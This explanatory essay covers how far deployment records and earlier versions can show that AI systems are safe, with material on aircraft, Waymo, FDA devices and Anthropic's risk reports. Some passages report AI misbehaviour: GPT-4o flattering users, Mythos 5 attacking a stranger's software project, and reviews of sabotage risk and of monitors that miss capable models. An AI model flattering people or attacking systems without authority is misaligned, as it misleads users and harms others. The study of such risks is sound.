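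Schäbe and Braband checked whether the Therac-25 would have met the standard IEC 61508 on 2 June 1985, the day before its first incident. They assumed that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments by then and generously counted each as an hour of operation. The standard requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for its lowest safety level, which is the figure the rule of three gives for a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. Even without a single failure, 50,000 hours would have been far too few.

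By the same rule, 50,000 treatments without an accident give an upper bound of 60 accidents per million. The next 50,000 or so treatments included six accidents, or 120 per million. These numbers are so small and uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. But the operators had also learned to type faster, and hardly anyone would have thought to record that change in the conditions of use.

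Ariane 5, a European rocket, failed on its first flight in June 1996 after its engineers had reused a navigation unit from the successful Ariane 4. They had tested the unit less because of its good record. Ariane 5 had much greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a number too large for part of the old software. The programmers had left that part unprotected because they thought such a number was physically impossible or very unlikely. The main and back-up computers both crashed, and the autopilot treated their diagnostic data as real positions and speeds. Even if the unit had worked on all 116 missions that Ariane 4 flew up to 2003, the rule of three would give only an upper bound of 2.6 percent on its failure rate per flight, and that bound would apply only to flights like Ariane 4's.

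Even a long record that meets every condition has limits. For equipment at the two strictest safety levels, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation, along with at least two years' experience, a safety analysis and detailed documentation of even minor changes. A million hours without a failure would, alone, show only that the failure rate is no higher than 3 per million hours. At that rate, a railway running 1,000 such units day and night could have 26 failures a year, so most of the assurance has to come from the analysis.

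### How a short safe period can justify a longer one

Aviation has this problem in an extreme form. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) cites the requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That lifetime could include 100 million to a billion flights, while flight tests before certification might provide 1,000. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 333 flights. Regulators certify aircraft anyway, and the paper offers an explanation of why this can be reasonable.

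Their argument combines the flight record with a second kind of evidence. Before certification, reviewers examine the software's requirements and code at length. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. This work gives the reviewers some confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault at all, and software without a fault won't fail however often the aircraft flies. If *q* is the chance of failure on each flight when there is a fault, then:

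P(*n* safe flights) = P(no fault) + P(fault) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows. If the reviewers are 99 percent sure there is no fault, the probability of a lifetime without failure is at least 99 percent.

Passengers also want some protection in case there is a fault, and the flight record can provide evidence of that protection. Nobody knows *q*, and when a record contains few or no failures, the forecast depends heavily on what one assumes about *q*. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore applies Bayes' rule with whichever assumption gives the worst forecast.

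For example, suppose the reviewers are 90 percent sure of the software and the aircraft has made 1,000 test flights without a failure. They want to forecast the next 1,000.

1. Of 1,000 designs that reviewers trusted this much, 900 would have no fault and 100 would have one.
2. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure on about one flight in 1,400. A much more frequent fault would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much rarer one would probably stay hidden for the next 1,000 flights as well.
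3. At that rate, 49 of the 100 faulty designs would get through the tests, which leaves 949 designs with a clean record.
4. Of those 49, 24 would also get through the next 1,000 flights. So 924 of the 949 designs, or 97.4 percent, would make the next 1,000 flights safely.

Any other value of *q* gives a better forecast. The result depends on how far ahead the forecast looks compared with the length of the record:

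| Flights to come, compared with safe flights so far | Chance of no failure if reviewers were 90% sure | If they were 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | at least 99.6% | at least 99.96% |
| The same number | at least 97.4% | at least 99.7% |
| Ten times as many | at least 92.7% | at least 99.3% |
| Any number | at least 90% | at least 99% |

A regulator therefore needs, on the first day, a forecast only for perhaps the first six months, when a few aircraft are flying, and not for the aircraft's whole lifetime. If those months pass safely, they are added to the record, which then supports a forecast for the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping. If the record doubled at each stage, it would grow from 1,000 flights to 100 million in about 17 stages, and the forecast probability of completing each stage safely would be at least 97.4 percent.

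On the first day, the guarantee for all 17 stages together is still only 90 percent, because bootstrapping doesn't remove faults. It helps because a frequent fault will probably appear while the fleet is small. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Bishop and colleagues, who argue that bootstrapping is inevitable for self-driving cars and propose a way to limit the risk at each stage.

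The argument depends on prior confidence that the software has no faults, and that confidence must come from something other than the clean record. Without it, the worst-case forecast falls to zero, however long the record. Someone who started out certain that the software would fail on nearly every flight could only attribute the clean record to extraordinary luck. Nobody would seriously claim that a chatbot has no faults, so the aircraft argument doesn't directly apply to it.

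Other versions of the method start from a weaker belief. Suppose an assessor is 80 percent sure that a product fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and has no other opinion about it. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the assessor can be at least 91 percent sure that it fails less than once in 1,000. After 3,000, the assessor can be at least 98 percent sure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that contain some failures, as the record of any large fleet of cars will.

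Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate the prior confidence for aircraft software. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 similar systems they would expect ever to fail. The other is to count how many similar systems have been used without ever failing, though unreported failures and withdrawn products would again be a problem. They accept that both methods have weaknesses, and they present their account as a theory to be tested by checking whether the numbers work and whether certifiers find it plausible.

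Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that even conservative methods can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions when the record lacks detail. Their example is a safety monitor that decides when to intervene in a self-driving car's driving, for instance by braking. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four real dangers.

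Their monitor also has the lender's problem of missing outcomes. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, nobody knows whether it would have crashed without braking. An analyst has to simulate what would have happened from the data recorded before the car braked, and the answer depends on the simulation.

### Records that companies keep for regulators

Much of the public evidence about AI products in use comes from records that companies keep for other reasons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often mistake such records for data designed to compare products. Its main example is self-driving cars.

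California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the automation switched off or a human driver took over. Disengagements per mile are a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer than one that tests in city traffic. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and some testing outside California. The state has since changed its reporting rules, so even one company's figures may not be comparable from year to year.

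NHTSA's national crash reports have different gaps. Companies have to report certain crashes, but the reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower rate than one with 5 crashes in 1 million miles. Several reports may describe the same crash, and the first details may be incomplete or unverified. Companies also differ in how much they can find out about their crashes, so a company with better sensors may appear more dangerous because it detects more of them.

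Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret such data. It should state which ability they want to judge, which outcome represents it, how they measure the opportunities to fail, which conditions the claim covers, what they compare the system with, and who controlled the data. The paper is a position paper with no new measurements, and good traffic researchers already do most of what it recommends. Its most useful advice for other AI products is to plan the records before release, because a company often can't recover missing information later. For example, if a chatbot company keeps only the complaints, nobody can work out a failure rate from them.

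Lin and colleagues also note that the company that runs a system usually has both the best data about it and the strongest interest in a good result. They don't think this makes the company's own analysis invalid, but the company should publish its definitions and methods, and outsiders should repeat the work where they can.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's record is unusually good evidence because it includes both the miles driven and a comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, its cars had about 180 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars also had 95 percent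 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 compared with the 58 expected for human drivers.

Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent lower. The comparison group is all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The figures show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the drivers now on those roads, which is a lower standard than sober, attentive drivers.

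Researchers outside Waymo reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. Companies have to report even minor scrapes involving automated cars, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes met or might have met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The researchers still needed Waymo's mileage data, and they say that reading every description won't be practical as fleets grow.

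The two studies' results differ much more for individual cities. The IIHS city figures come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

| Area | Waymo's study: reduction in injury crashes | IIHS study: reduction in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |
| All areas studied | 82% | 68% |

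San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities in one study and the smallest in the other. The studies count different kinds of crash and cover different periods, and the results depend heavily on the human figures used for comparison. Waymo adjusts its human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also notes that under-reporting may vary from place to place. If drivers in San Francisco report fewer of their minor crashes to the police, the IIHS method would make them look safer than they are. Waymo does better than human drivers in every city in both studies, but the size of its advantage depends on choices of method that a headline figure doesn't show.

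The human figures in Waymo's comparison also exclude freeways, so the 82 percent reduction is evidence about surface streets. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In April 2026 its safety committee began reviewing six events from that month in which cars had failed to recognise freeway construction zones, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The company later recalled all 3,871 cars with the same generation of its driving system. Its recall notice listed "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as one cause. By then there had been at least 13 such events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *10 freeway closure*.

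Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

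Waymo says these recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not have appeared in its crash figures, even if those figures had covered freeways. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures and no mistakes. Miles on ordinary streets don't count towards that number.

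Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles. A strict proven-in-use rule would divide the 271 million miles among many different products, each with a much shorter record. Researchers are studying how much of a record can carry over, for example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026). Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, rather than past miles alone to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. It says it then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

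## When a new version inherits the trust earned by an old one

Under the strict proven-in-use rule, a company that releases a new model every few months would always be starting its record from nothing. Developers and regulators therefore often argue from the old version to the new one:

1. The old model was acceptable.
2. The new model is similar to it.
3. So the new model is acceptable.

An old version's record can be good evidence about a new one. For example, the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as OpenAI's simulation did. But the inference is weakest when a lot has changed between versions, which is when a developer most needs it to be right.

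Trust in an old model should carry over to a new version only if the two are similar in the respects that matter for the claim. A new version can share nearly all its design and training with the old one and still flatter people more, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. People also have to use the new version in much the same way. Engineers moved a navigation unit from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, where it was used under different conditions. Somebody must also have validated the old model. If the only evidence for it is that people used it, they had no good reason to trust it, and its record gives them no reason to trust the new version.

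Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that the old model is adequate, and 95 percent sure that an adequate model would stay adequate after a planned update. Without new tests, the developer can be at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent sure that the new model is adequate. That may be enough for a minor product, but after ten such updates with no new evidence, this lower bound falls to 54 percent.

Small losses can also add up even when every version passes its test. Suppose a company accepts a new version if it scores no more than one percentage point below the last one. If the first version answers 90 percent of questions correctly, the tenth update could answer only 80 percent. Comparing each version with the first as well, by the same rule, would limit the total loss to one point. But the users may also change gradually, and then even the first version's score would no longer show how well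 it serves them.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

American medical device regulation has a formal version of this argument. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one or more predicates. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) defines these as legally marketed devices with a similar intended use. The rule therefore covers similarity and use, but it requires no evidence of the predicate's quality beyond its being legally on sale. A chain of predicates can even begin with a device that was on sale before the 1976 law behind the route and that the FDA had never reviewed.

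Comparing a new device with its predicate saves a lot of work. A manufacturer that gives a well-understood thermometer a new casing shouldn't have to run a clinical trial. The comparison works less well for software that learns from data, because two programs with the same intended use can make quite different mistakes. A program for finding lung tumours may do badly on scans from one make of machine, and its predicate's success wouldn't reveal this if the predicate had learned from different scans.

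A predicate can also have known faults. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) notes that manufacturers may use a device as a predicate even if it has had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of harm to health or death. This can be reasonable, since the new device may copy everything except the fault. But the study found that devices with a Class I recall were several times as likely as comparable devices to have a predicate that had also had one. This association doesn't show how often a new device inherited the same fault, but it suggests that a predicate's history deserves a closer look.

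Most recalled devices in the US came through the 510(k) route. On its own, this is weak evidence against the route, because nearly all devices on the market came through it too.

### Recalls of AI devices with and without clinical validation

A better comparison is between cleared devices that had their own clinical evidence and those that didn't. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k), which doesn't require manufacturers to test them prospectively on people. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into those with no reported validation, those validated on past data, and those validated in a prospective trial.

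Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. Seventy-nine of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4 percent of the validated devices had been recalled, about 10 percent of the others would have been. The estimate was adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on past data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial.

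All 950 devices had FDA clearance, so clearance can't explain the difference in recalls. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that comparison with a predicate is no substitute for clinical validation. It doesn't prove that validation prevented recalls, because careful manufacturers may both validate more and make better devices. Some manufacturers may also have done tests that their public summaries left out.

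Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality too, because somebody has to notice the fault first. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early. More hospitals may also use their products, which would give faults more chances to appear, but the study didn't measure how much each device was used. It also left out software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022, so it probably missed some failures.

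### How AI developers argue from earlier models

Developers of general-purpose models use the same argument without a formal rule. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The assessment centred on Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic argued that it also applied to Opus 4.1 and to future models within a stated scope.

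METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, checked the argument and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Opus 4.1 fell within the scope. Part of the case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The public version left out the figure for commercial reasons. METR thought this was justified, but other outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement that the models were similar enough.

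METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear how much its conclusion depended on test results, on informal early trials or on continuity with earlier models. Without that information, a reader who later learns that one of these was wrong can't tell whether the conclusion still stands. But METR itself relied partly on its experience with previous models when it judged that Opus 4 was unlikely to be doing some kinds of harmful reasoning that the tests didn't detect, though it considered this possible in theory.

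Evidence from earlier models can matter more when it is hardest to check whether it applies to a new one. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and the tasks were too easy to establish a limit. METR therefore also relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 was a "roughly on-trend" advance and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

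For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of previous models and trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 working days. Both assessments concerned the models' ability to do AI research, and METR described them as preliminary. Neither tested whether the model would attack a stranger's software project, as Mythos 5 did in July.

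Anthropic's February 2026 argument about AI that automates research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", as METR (2026) describes it. If Opus 4.6 is too weak to do something dangerous, a less capable model should be too, but this reasoning doesn't show that a more capable model is safe. METR's original review also found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion for Opus 4.6, so the conclusion wasn't well supported for less capable models either.

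Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four grounds for thinking that its latest ones have no severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. Misalignment here means aims or tendencies that the developer didn't intend. The other grounds are Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to make models misbehave, the way it trained the new models, and direct tests of their behavior. The report spends about one page on the argument from earlier models and six on the direct tests, so Anthropic isn't simply assuming that the new models resemble the old ones. One limitation the report lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

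Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, is a recent example of such a change. It could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically, which Anthropic's earlier models couldn't do, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anyone who applied a verdict on the models of early 2026 to Mythos Preview, because previous steps had been small, would have missed this new ability, which was the most important change. Anthropic judged that Model 2, an unreleased successor to Mythos 5 that its staff already used heavily, was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks but not as big a leap as Mythos Preview had been.

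The old verdict can also turn out to be wrong. In August, Anthropic reported that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anyone who had cleared a later model because it was similar to those in the February report would have inherited the error. A developer that relies on old verdicts therefore needs a list of the decisions that depend on each one, so that it can reopen them if that verdict changes.

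### Safe because it is weak

Trusting a new version because of an old one can be a mistake even when the verdict on the old one was right. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim in its August report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

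The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

Low risk for this reason doesn't pass to a stronger successor. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something harmful, to be capable of it, and to get past the safeguards. With made-up numbers, the chance for the old model might be:

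0.10 (attempts it) × 0.01 (is capable of it) × 0.50 (gets past the safeguards) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The new model has the same tendencies and the same safeguards, but the chance that it is capable of the attack is 50 percent:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 1 in 40

The risk is 50 times as high, although the two models are similar in every respect except ability. In practice the last number would probably rise too, because a monitor that catches a weak model's clumsy attempts may miss a capable model's better ones.

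The old model's clean record is little help here. If the old model could hardly ever have succeeded in causing a catastrophe, we would expect none whether or not it had harmful tendencies. If its training had made it safe, there would be some reason to trust a successor trained in the same way, though someone would still have to check that the training worked as well on a more capable model.

Limits on ability have also been short-lived. One of Anthropic's three main arguments in October 2025 was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. Eight months later, METR described Mythos 5's limit as fully automating research projects that last several weeks. That is harder than completing a long task, so the two limits don't measure the same thing. Still, the October argument no longer worked for Anthropic's best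 models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, a limit that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last about six months. Finding that a new model is "on-trend" would also be less reassuring, because the result depends on which period's trend one uses.

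A low-risk verdict can be correct even when a warning sign is already present. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who applied only the low-risk verdict to a new version would miss the possible threshold crossing, which is the more useful finding.

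### How much of an old record carries over

Safety engineers have usually treated an old record as either fully valid or worthless after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* offers a way to count part of it, using the conservative Bayesian method that Rushby and colleagues applied to aircraft. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and must now drive through spring and summer in the same city. The evidence is divided into scenarios, which are short stretches of driving in which the car either fails or doesn't.

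An assessor starts with three beliefs:

1. The assessor is 80 percent sure that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000.
2. The assessor is equally sure of the same limit in summer.
3. The assessor is 90 percent sure that the car is no worse in summer than in winter. Difficult conditions, which make up 14 percent of winter scenarios but 9 percent of summer ones, support this belief.

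The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. As in the aircraft example, the method finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with these three. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter record, the paper gives a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off. About 120 more summer scenarios without a failure would raise it as much.

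The table shows why the winter record stops helping, using an assessor's beliefs about 1,000 hypothetical cars. "Safe" cars never fail, and "unsafe" cars fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 scenarios.

| Cars at the start | In winter | In summer | Left after a very long clean winter | Left after 200 clean summer scenarios as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Safe | Safe | 700 | 700 |
| 100 | Safe | Unsafe | 100 | 82 |
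| 100 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Fail almost always | Safe | 0 | 0 |

Of the 782 cars left, 700 are safe in summer, or about 90 percent. The cars in the second row set this limit. They represent the assessor's 10 percent doubt about whether the change made things worse, and only summer driving can expose them, because they would pass any number of winter tests. Another million clean scenarios in winter would leave the confidence at about 90 percent, but about 2,650 in summer would raise it to 99 percent.

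The paper omits the proof, and its exact figures look a little too high for a guaranteed minimum. If the safe cars fail once in 10,000 scenarios, which the three beliefs also allow, confidence after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios is only about 85 percent. This lower figure strengthens the paper's main point that an old record can replace only some of the new testing.

The researchers count software updates and retraining as changes of context, but so far they have worked out only the change of season. Changes to the system itself, which they leave for later work, will be harder. The assessor could use weather statistics to justify being 90 percent sure that summer was no worse. A developer that has retrained a chatbot has no comparable statistics, and would have to justify that 90 percent with tests of the new model or with the rate at which past updates made things worse. That rate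 is only as reliable as the developer's records of updates that went wrong.

### A new model behind the same name

People may not know there is a new version. OpenAI released its sycophantic update of April 2025 under the existing name GPT-4o, so a company that had tested its product on GPT-4o a month earlier could have quoted results for a model its customers were no longer using. Similarly, a product's record of satisfactory conversations under one name may come from several different models.

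A customer can look for unannounced changes to a model by asking it the same questions at regular intervals. Suppose a company has 400 test questions, and the share the model answers correctly falls from 90 to 87.5 percent. Scores on two different sets of 400 questions could easily differ that much by chance, but with the same questions the company can count how many results changed in each direction. If 12 went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, something has probably changed, because chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.3 percent of the time. This method finds only faults that the questions cover, so questions about delivery times would not have revealed that GPT-4o had begun to praise bad ideas.

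Some providers let business customers stay on one version of a model, which keeps old test results relevant for longer. Staying on one version doesn't protect customers against faults in the provider's servers, like those that affected Claude in 2025. It also delays improvements, so a customer who had chosen to stay on the faulty GPT-4o would have kept it after everyone else got the repaired one. Providers eventually retire old versions, and the customer then has to move to a newer model, perhaps several versions later, and deal with all the accumulated changes at once.

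A provider tests its model by itself or in its own product, and a customer who builds on that model then adds instructions, documents, tools and a different group of users. Suppose a provider accurately reports that its model answers 95 percent of legal questions correctly when it has the right document. A firm uses the model in a legal advice service whose search software finds the right document 90 percent of the time. If the model always gets the answer wrong without that document, the service answers 85.5 percent of questions correctly. Nobody has made a false claim, but a client who relies on the provider's 95 percent will get nearly three times as many wrong answers as they expect.

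A model's bad test results often carry over to products built on it better than its good ones do. If a model can't add up figures reliably, an accounting product built on it probably won't either, unless the product's makers give the model a calculator. Even if the model adds well, the product may still read the wrong column. A firm can therefore use a provider's tests to rule out unsuitable models cheaply, but it needs to test the finished product to show that it works. It also needs to repeat those tests when the provider changes the model, even if its own software has stayed the same.

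## What evidence to require before a release

A developer that can't rely on an old version's record needs new evidence for each release. The table lists seven things that a customer, regulator or board could reasonably ask for, and the mistake each one guards against in inferring validation from deployment.

| What the developer provides | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A written claim that names the people and the use it covers | A good result on one task passes for proof of another, as with Epic's first sepsis model |
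| Pass marks fixed before testing | Managers who want to launch can decide afterwards that a poor result was good enough |
| Test data that the incumbent didn't shape, or a correction for its influence | The incumbent's choices determine which clicks or repayments anyone can observe |
| A fresh test of the chosen candidate | The winning score includes the luck that helped the candidate win |
| A reviewer who can block the release | Managers ignore a warning, as in Michigan |
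| A forecast of how often the model will fail in use | After release, the company can call almost any failure rate normal |
| Release in stages, with rules for stopping | A fault that the tests missed reaches every user at once |

Most of these ideas are familiar. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces the first to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) combines several of the others in one framework. It argues that the evidence should concern the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and data, and that it should expire when any of these changes. The framework is still only a specification, and Srivastava doesn't claim that it leads to better decisions.

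### A bank updates its chatbot

Suppose a bank wants to replace the language model behind a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week and resolves 70 percent of questions. The bank has compared five candidate models and picked one that it hopes will resolve 73 percent.

The company first writes down its claim that, for customers who write in English about their own accounts, the new version will resolve more questions than the old one and make a serious error in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A serious error is false information about a fee, a deadline or a customer's rights that could cost the customer at least $50.

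By the rule of three, a pass mark of zero serious errors in 3,000 conversations would support the claim that the model makes fewer than one per 1,000, with 95 percent confidence, but it would fail many good models. A model that makes 0.3 serious errors per 1,000 conversations has only a 41 percent chance of passing. With 10,500 conversations, the bank can allow up to five serious errors at the same confidence, and the same model would pass 90 percent of the time. If staff need two minutes to read each conversation, the review would take 350 hours, or just under two weeks for five people.

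The conversations shouldn't all come from the old chatbot's records, because those leave out customers who found it useless and phoned instead. The bank draws its test questions from chats, phone calls and emails, in proportion to how customers ask for help. Some groups of customers may need their own samples. If the bank had included Spanish speakers in the claim and they made up a tenth of the sample, finding no serious errors in their 1,050 conversations would still be compatible with a rate of 2.9 per 1,000.

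The bank didn't use any of these questions to choose among the five candidates, so luck in that selection can't inflate the result. If the candidate fails, the bank needs new questions for the next attempt. It also has to record the failure, because each attempt gives a model with an error rate right at the limit another 5 percent chance of passing.

The reviewer could be the head of complaints, as long as they don't report to the manager in charge of the launch and the release can't go ahead without their approval. Readers should also tell the reviewer about problems that aren't on the list of serious errors. Testers at OpenAI were uneasy about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but no rule allowed their unease to stop the launch.

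Suppose the readers find three serious errors in the 10,500 conversations. The candidate passes, and the bank records a forecast of 0.29 errors per 1,000, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.06 to 0.84. The bank then sets the stopping rules before releasing the new version in stages.

| Stage | Conversations that staff read | Serious errors expected | Stop at | False alarm, if the forecast is right | Chance of stopping a version that makes 5 errors per 1,000 |
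|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: 1% of customers | All 1,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3% | 88% |
| Week 2: 10% of customers | All 10,000 | 2.9 | 8 | 0.9% | Almost 100% |
| After that: everyone | 2,000 a week, chosen at random | 0.6 | 4 | 0.3% a week | 99% a week |

A version that made 5 serious errors per 1,000 conversations would make about 500 in its first week if it were released to every customer at once, but only about 5 in the first stage. The second stage also gives a reliable estimate of the benefit. If the bank compares 10,000 conversations from each of the new and old versions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to confirm a 3-point gain.

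A credit union with 500 conversations a week couldn't meet this standard, because collecting 10,500 would take about five months. It could make a narrower claim instead, for example that the chatbot drafts useful replies for staff to check before sending. As long as staff do check them, wrong drafts do less harm, so the credit union needs less evidence.

### Who has to show what

The bank didn't build the model, so it depends on the developer for some of the evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a way to divide the work. An institution would have to present a "validity case" before relying on a model's output in decisions that seriously affect people. The case would explain why the evidence supports each claim behind those decisions.

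The model's provider would give evidence of what the model can do and of its known limitations. The deployer would have to show that this evidence applies to its own customers and working practices, and justify the decisions it makes using the model's output. An assessor would then examine whether the evidence supports the use. Mukundan and colleagues want an independent assessor where the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or the institution has an incentive to judge itself leniently.

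A medical trial illustrates why the provider's evidence isn't enough. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some people left out important information, some models misunderstood what people told them, and some people didn't follow good advice. A provider could therefore truthfully report strong results on medical questions for a chatbot that doesn't help patients recognise what is wrong with them.

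Mukundan and colleagues work through an example from hiring. An employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. This involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The model predicts who will stay. The employer tested this only on people it had hired, so it doesn't know whether the prediction works for all applicants.
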